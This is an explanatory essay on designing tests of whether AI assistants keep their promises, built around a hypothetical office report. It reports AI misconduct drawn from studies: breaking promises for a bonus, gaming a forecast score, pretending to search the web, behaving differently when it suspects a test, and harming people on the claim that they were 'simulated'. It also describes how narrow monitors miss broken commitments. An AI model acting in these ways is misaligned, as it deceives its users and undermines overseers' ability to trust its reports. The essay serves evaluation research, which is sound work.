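Over a long run, comparing the report with the log requires reading more than the recent messages. Andon Labs uses other models to monitor its vending agents as they work, but to save money it shows these monitors only a small window of messages at a time, and they often can't verify whether an agent is telling the truth. The company also occasionally exports the history in large overlapping chunks and has a reasoning model search them for misconduct. The monitors would easily miss a promise made on Monday and dropped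 on Friday. The longer review could catch it, though perhaps only after Alice's meeting.

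## How the reliability of commitments could be tested

If Alice hasn't received the report by Friday evening, she can't tell why from that alone. The assistant may have had no way to send it, or it may have forgotten, misjudged the time, obeyed a colleague who had no right to cancel, or dropped the report for something more rewarding. These failures need different repairs, such as a new tool, a better record or another model. The experiments described so far each examined one or two causes, on different models and tasks, so an operator can't use them to tell which cause matters most for its own assistant.

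### Five causes of a missing report

A tester could simulate Alice's week at the office. On Monday Alice asks for the report, and the assistant answers in its own words. Software simulates the supplier, the colleagues and the passage of time until Friday evening, and logs every tool call. The tester runs a baseline version and other versions that each change one of its conditions. In the baseline, the assistant has the tools it needs, the data arrive on Wednesday, the assistant can see the commitment record when Friday's session starts, and nobody asks for anything else.

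| Cause of failure | What the tester changes | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Takes away the email tool before Monday | The assistant promises the report anyway |
| Forgotten | Leaves the record in a file that the assistant has to open | It sends the report less often than with the record in view |
| Mistimed | Has the data arrive two hours before the deadline | It sends the report late, or sends it before the data are complete |
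| Wrongly released | Has a colleague without standing call the report off | It drops the report without asking Alice |
| Broken for gain | Offers a bonus for another job on Friday afternoon | It sends the report less often than when the same job carries no bonus |

The tester needs some requests that the assistant can fulfil in order to catch needless refusals, which Tang and colleagues also counted. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) pairs each of 32 blocked retail tasks with a feasible one. Similarly, a version in which Alice herself cancels would catch an assistant that ignores every cancellation.

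The last row includes an unpaid job because any extra work can distract the assistant from its promise. Suppose the assistant sends the report in 95% of runs with no other job, 88% with an unpaid job and 70% with a paid one. Distraction then accounts for 7 points of the 25-point drop and the bonus for the other 18.

Timing should be tested in a separate version because a model can remember a promise, know the deadline and still start too late. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) asked models to estimate how long their own tasks would take. When the researchers chose pairs of tasks whose apparent complexity was a poor guide to running time, models picked the slower task no more often than chance, and sometimes less often. In the timing version, the tester can check the log to see when the assistant started work, whereas PM-Bench's score would combine a forgotten report with other mistakes.

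### Separating a breach from a justified change

A missing report is not always a failure. For example, Alice may have cancelled it, or the data may contain secret prices. For each run, the tester should record whether the assistant still owed the report, whether Alice got it, when the assistant told her about any change, and whether what it told her was true. People who don't know which model produced a run could judge whether a change was justified, using rules the tester wrote in advance.

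An assistant that finds the prices on Wednesday, tells Alice that day and sends a version without them on Friday has made a justified revision with prompt notice. If it holds the report back for the same good reason but doesn't tell her until Friday evening, the revision is still justified but the notice is poor. If it drops the report for a bonus and tells her on Wednesday, it has broken its promise, even though the prompt notice gives her two days to find other figures. The tester can measure how promptly the assistant gave notice by counting the hours between when it had the relevant information and when it told Alice.

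A single score would hide these differences. Suppose a delivered report earns one point and a prompt warning earns half a point. An assistant that delivers half its reports and warns Alice about the rest scores 75%, and so does one that delivers three quarters and says nothing about the others. Alice can plan around a missing report only if she is warned. But an assistant could earn credit by warning her every week, so the tester should also count warnings about reports that then arrive on time.

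*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping such measures separate and setting a minimum acceptable result for them before testing begins. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines several measures into one score, but leaves safety out because an average could conceal a rare catastrophe.

### Whether the promise makes a difference

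A helpful assistant might send Alice the report even if it had promised nothing. To find out, the tester needs a control arm, a set of runs in which Alice says that the report would be useful and the assistant makes no promise. The effect of having promised is then

P(act | promised) − P(act | not promised)

If the assistant sends the report in 85% of runs with a promise and 80% of runs without one, the promise raises the rate by 5 percentage points. To give both groups the same information, the runs without a promise should include an equally prominent note saying that Alice would like the report. Otherwise, the difference partly measures the effect of a reminder.

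A small effect isn't necessarily bad, since an assistant that sends 99% of reports either way serves Alice well. The effect is most informative in the version with a bonus, where the assistant has a reason to do something else.

Deciding who makes the promise is harder. If the assistant chooses whether to promise, it may promise only the reports that are easy to deliver. If the tester writes the promise, the assistant may treat it as someone else's word, and the deciders in Vanberg's experiment gave almost no weight to other people's promises. One solution is to have Alice ask for a promise in a random half of the runs and say in the rest that she doesn't need one, while the assistant still writes its own reply in both cases.

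Suppose the agent promises to send a report in 90% of the runs in which Alice asks for a promise and 10% of the runs in which she doesn't, and sends the report 12 percentage points more often when she asks. Her request raised the rate of promising by 80 points, so promising made the agent about 12 / 0.8 = 15 points more likely to send the report in the runs where her request determined whether it promised. This assumes that asking for a promise affects the outcome only through the promise. Asking could also make the agent think the report is important, so Alice should stress its importance equally whether or not she asks.

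### Rerunning the week from one moment

A tester can sample many of the histories that could follow a promise, although Alice sees only one. The tester saves the state of the agent and the simulated office on Monday, just after the promise, and runs the rest of the week repeatedly from there. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes software that saves an agent's files and running processes and starts many copies from the same point. Each copy continues from the next instruction, with no sign that it has been restored from a saved state.

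If the assistant keeps its promise in 270 of 300 reruns from Monday, its chance of keeping it, as of Monday, is about 90%. The reruns sample the histories in the tree that pass through Monday, and likelier histories come up more often. The result is a better guide to the assistant's conduct than the outcome on a single Friday, which could be due to luck.

The tester can also use reruns to find when the assistant made a mistake. If the assistant breaks its promise in one run, the tester can restart that run from each evening of the week. Suppose the assistant keeps its promise in 90% of reruns from Tuesday evening and in none from Wednesday evening. It then probably did something on Wednesday that made the report impossible, such as deleting the data.

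The same technique works for comparing arms. *RippleCP* (2026) measures whether saving a coding agent's progress at a given point is worthwhile. The researchers start two runs from the same earlier saved state, one that saves at that point and one that doesn't, and let both reach the same later failure. Because the agent behaves randomly, a single pair can mislead, so they repeat unstable pairs and never discard a result because it supports the opposite conclusion. A tester could use the same design by saving the state before Alice decides whether to ask for a promise.

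A saved state is never complete. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which saves and restores an agent's web browser, warns that a restored copy may not have the same future if outside services are involved. *RippleCP* doesn't save running processes, and uses the transcript to reconstruct what the agent had seen. The language model usually runs on another company's servers, and that company may change it between reruns.

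Reruns also vary only in ways the tester allows. If the simulated supplier always delivers its data on Wednesday, no rerun includes a late delivery, and if the mail server sometimes fails, the tester has chosen how often. The 90% is therefore a probability within the simulation.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how much differences between a test environment and the real one can matter. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used these replies to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of their largest errors came from differences between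 the two environments. With a perfectly faithful test environment, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

Williams and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In a separate coding test, one language model simulated the agent's tools, and another tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. At first, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the simulator could consult the original run, the project's files, past tool responses and read-only network services. A convincing test of Alice's assistant would similarly need real supplier emails and real folders, with a block on sending anything to the real Alice.

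### Passing the promise to a new instance

In the inherited-promise arm, a new instance starts on Friday with only the commitment record. The tester compares it with an instance that still has the full conversation from Monday.

If the fresh instance sends 75% of the reports and the other sends 90%, the record may lack information from the conversation, or the model may give less weight to a promise it only reads about. The tester can separate these explanations by editing the record. Adding the missing details should raise the fresh instance's rate if the problem is missing information. Changing "an earlier assistant promised" to "you promised" should raise it if the model doesn't regard the promise as its own.

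An upgraded model then receives the same record. A newer model may simply be better or worse at sending reports, so the tester also has to measure how often it keeps promises it made itself. Imagine these results:

| Model working on Friday | Keeps its own promises | Keeps promises it knows only from the record |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 86% |
| New model | 96% | 80% |

An operator that looked only at the first column would upgrade confidently and then lose more reports that week than if it had waited. Williams and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they gave one model conversations that another had started. But they regenerated only a single reply, whereas here the new model has to work through a whole Friday.

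Some of the records should contain promises that the new instance ought not to carry out, because otherwise a model could get full marks by carrying out every promise it reads. For example, a record might be marked "open" although Alice cancelled in a later message, or the operator might have forbidden the email since Monday.

### How many runs are enough

If an assistant keeps 90% of its promises and each week is independent of the others, the chance that it delivers Alice's report eight weeks in a row is only 0.9⁸, or 43%. The chance that it delivers at least one of the eight reports is almost 100%, but that doesn't help Alice, who needs all of them.

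Counting how often an assistant succeeds on every one of several trials also distinguishes assistants with the same average success rate. One assistant might have a 90% chance of delivering any kind of report, while another always delivers nine kinds out of ten and never delivers the tenth. If the tester tries each kind eight times, the first assistant will deliver all eight times for about 43% of the kinds, and the second for 90%. Alice can work around the second assistant's failures by getting the tenth kind of report from somebody else.

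Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, running each task five times. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The study measures consistency on a task with success rate *p* as (2*p* − 1)², which is 0.64 for a 90% success rate and zero for 50%. An assistant that never sends a promised report would score 1, so the measure means little without the delivery rate.

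The result of a test also depends on what the tester counts as a success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends counting a task as successful only if the result and the stored data are right and there are no side effects. By that standard, the assistant succeeds if it sends Alice one report, marks the promise as kept and leaves her other files alone, but fails if it sends her three copies.

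Even a perfect run of successes leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure.

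Measuring the effect of a promise takes more runs than many testers expect. With 300 runs in each arm and success rates of 85% and 80%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 11 percentage points, so the promise might have no effect. The tester would need around 900 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

These calculations assume independent trials, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. In one of Wei and colleagues' cases, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in every run after the manager told it to. Running that case another hundred times would have added little information.

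Statisticians adjust for this by estimating an effective number of trials. If *n* runs come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 300 successes are 30 reruns of each of ten scenarios, with a correlation of 0.2. They then count as only about 44 independent trials (300 / 6.8), and the rule of three gives a limit of about 7% instead of 1%. If there have been no failures, the tester can't estimate the correlation from the data and has to assume a value. Writing more scenarios is better than rerunning the same few. For a similar reason, *RippleCP* resamples whole tasks when it estimates its uncertainty.

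Shared mistakes also matter after the test. Suppose an operator runs 100 copies of an assistant, each with a 1% chance of missing its Friday report. If they fail independently, an average of one report is missing each week. If they all fail together, 100 people go without a report on the same Friday, about once every two years on average. The average number of missing reports is the same, but no single colleague can fill in for all the copies at once.

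### Whether agents can forecast their own success

If an assistant gives odds, those odds need to be tested. The Brier score does this by averaging (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table shows how the score works for a report that has a true chance of 70%.

| The assistant says | Score if the report arrives | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
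|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The assistant gets the best (lowest) average score by giving honest odds. If the true chance is *p* and the assistant states *c*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)², which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. A tester can check the odds more directly by using reruns from a saved state to estimate *p* and comparing the estimate with what the assistant told Alice.

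A forecaster that controls the outcome can game the Brier score. An assistant that predicts a 0% chance of delivering and then delivers nothing gets a perfect score, so the tester must always report the delivery rate alongside it.

Most studies find that agents are far too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the chance that an agent running on the same model would succeed at each of 100 coding tasks. When the models reviewed the finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success against an actual rate of 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points.

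A second opinion from another company's model would have helped little. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a similar gap in mathematics. A model gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures. Its predictions averaged 61.7%, but it solved only 10.3% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time. But it ranked the problems fairly well, giving a solved problem a higher chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Alice could use such an assistant to judge which of two reports was more likely to arrive, but not how likely either was.

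Overconfidence leads to bad promises even if the agent reasons well from its estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes an experiment that offered models a series of contracts, each of which paid $1 for solving a programming task and cost $1 for failing. The researchers chose tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts. After some failures, Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became more selective and earned much more, while other models hardly changed.

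Agents also overestimate how well their work will do on cases they haven't seen. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, agents could test their work on practice cases before it was scored on hidden ones. When the hidden cases were designed to differ from the practice cases, the drop in score that agents expected was only 27% of the actual drop. An assistant that has tested its report program on last month's data may likewise be too confident that the program will work on this month's.

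Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models, especially Claude models, gave much more accurate confidence ratings after finishing a task than older models did. Training can also improve accuracy. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for accurately forecasting its own success while it carried out household tasks in a text-based game. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to under 12, and its success rate did not fall.

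The trained model could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. This ability would help an assistant decide whether to promise to do a task, but the assistant might not notice later that its attempt was going wrong.

All these forecasts concern ability, but a promise also depends on what the assistant will choose to do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct on tests of habits such as flattery and gaming a reward. The most advanced models' predictions matched the behavior of smaller models about as well as their own, so the predictions seem to reflect knowledge of AI assistants in general. If Alice wants to know whether her assistant would drop the report for a bonus, its results in the simulated office are better evidence than its own answer.

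### Models that suspect a test

Like the models in Vending-Bench, the assistant may behave well in the simulated office only because it thinks somebody is grading it. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

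A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it would anywhere else. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from a change in behaviour, and complains that Anthropic reports far more about the awareness. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, but the figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

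Experiments on the effect have had mixed results. Another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this quick study of a single environment very tentative.

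*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's purpose changed their success rates substantially, raising them if the stated purpose was correct and lowering them if it was wrong.

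The tester should therefore consider what Alice's assistant thinks the test measures. If it suspects a test of promise-keeping, it may keep every promise, and if it suspects a test of earning power, it may take the bonus. The tester can estimate how much such suspicions affect the results by running each version three times, once with no explanation, once with the true purpose in the prompt, and once with a false purpose.

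Comparing runs with and without a promise removes some of the problem, because suspicion that affects both arms equally cancels out. But an explicit promise followed by a tempting offer looks like a test, so models may be more suspicious in the runs with a promise. Suspicion can also build up over a simulated week. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) reports that it grew over one long conversation, and that a character designed to be wary voiced it most. The tester should therefore measure suspicion separately for each arm and each day, though a model's written reasoning may not reveal all of it.

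More realistic material should make tests harder for a model to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests, it labeled about 99% to 100% of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of simulated continuations of them. A tester could likewise start from real office conversations, with permission, instead of an invented scenario.

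Bad results remain informative even if the model suspects it is in a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had attacked real people during a test and often justified this with invalid arguments that the people were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence despite such reasoning. If the assistant breaks a promise because "Alice isn't real", that should therefore count against it.

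Good results in the simulation need to be checked against real use. The operator could take a random sample of real promises that have fallen due from its logs and score them by the same rules for delivery, justified revision and notice. If the assistant kept 98% of its promises in the simulated office but only 85% in the sample, the operator should tell Alice the lower figure.
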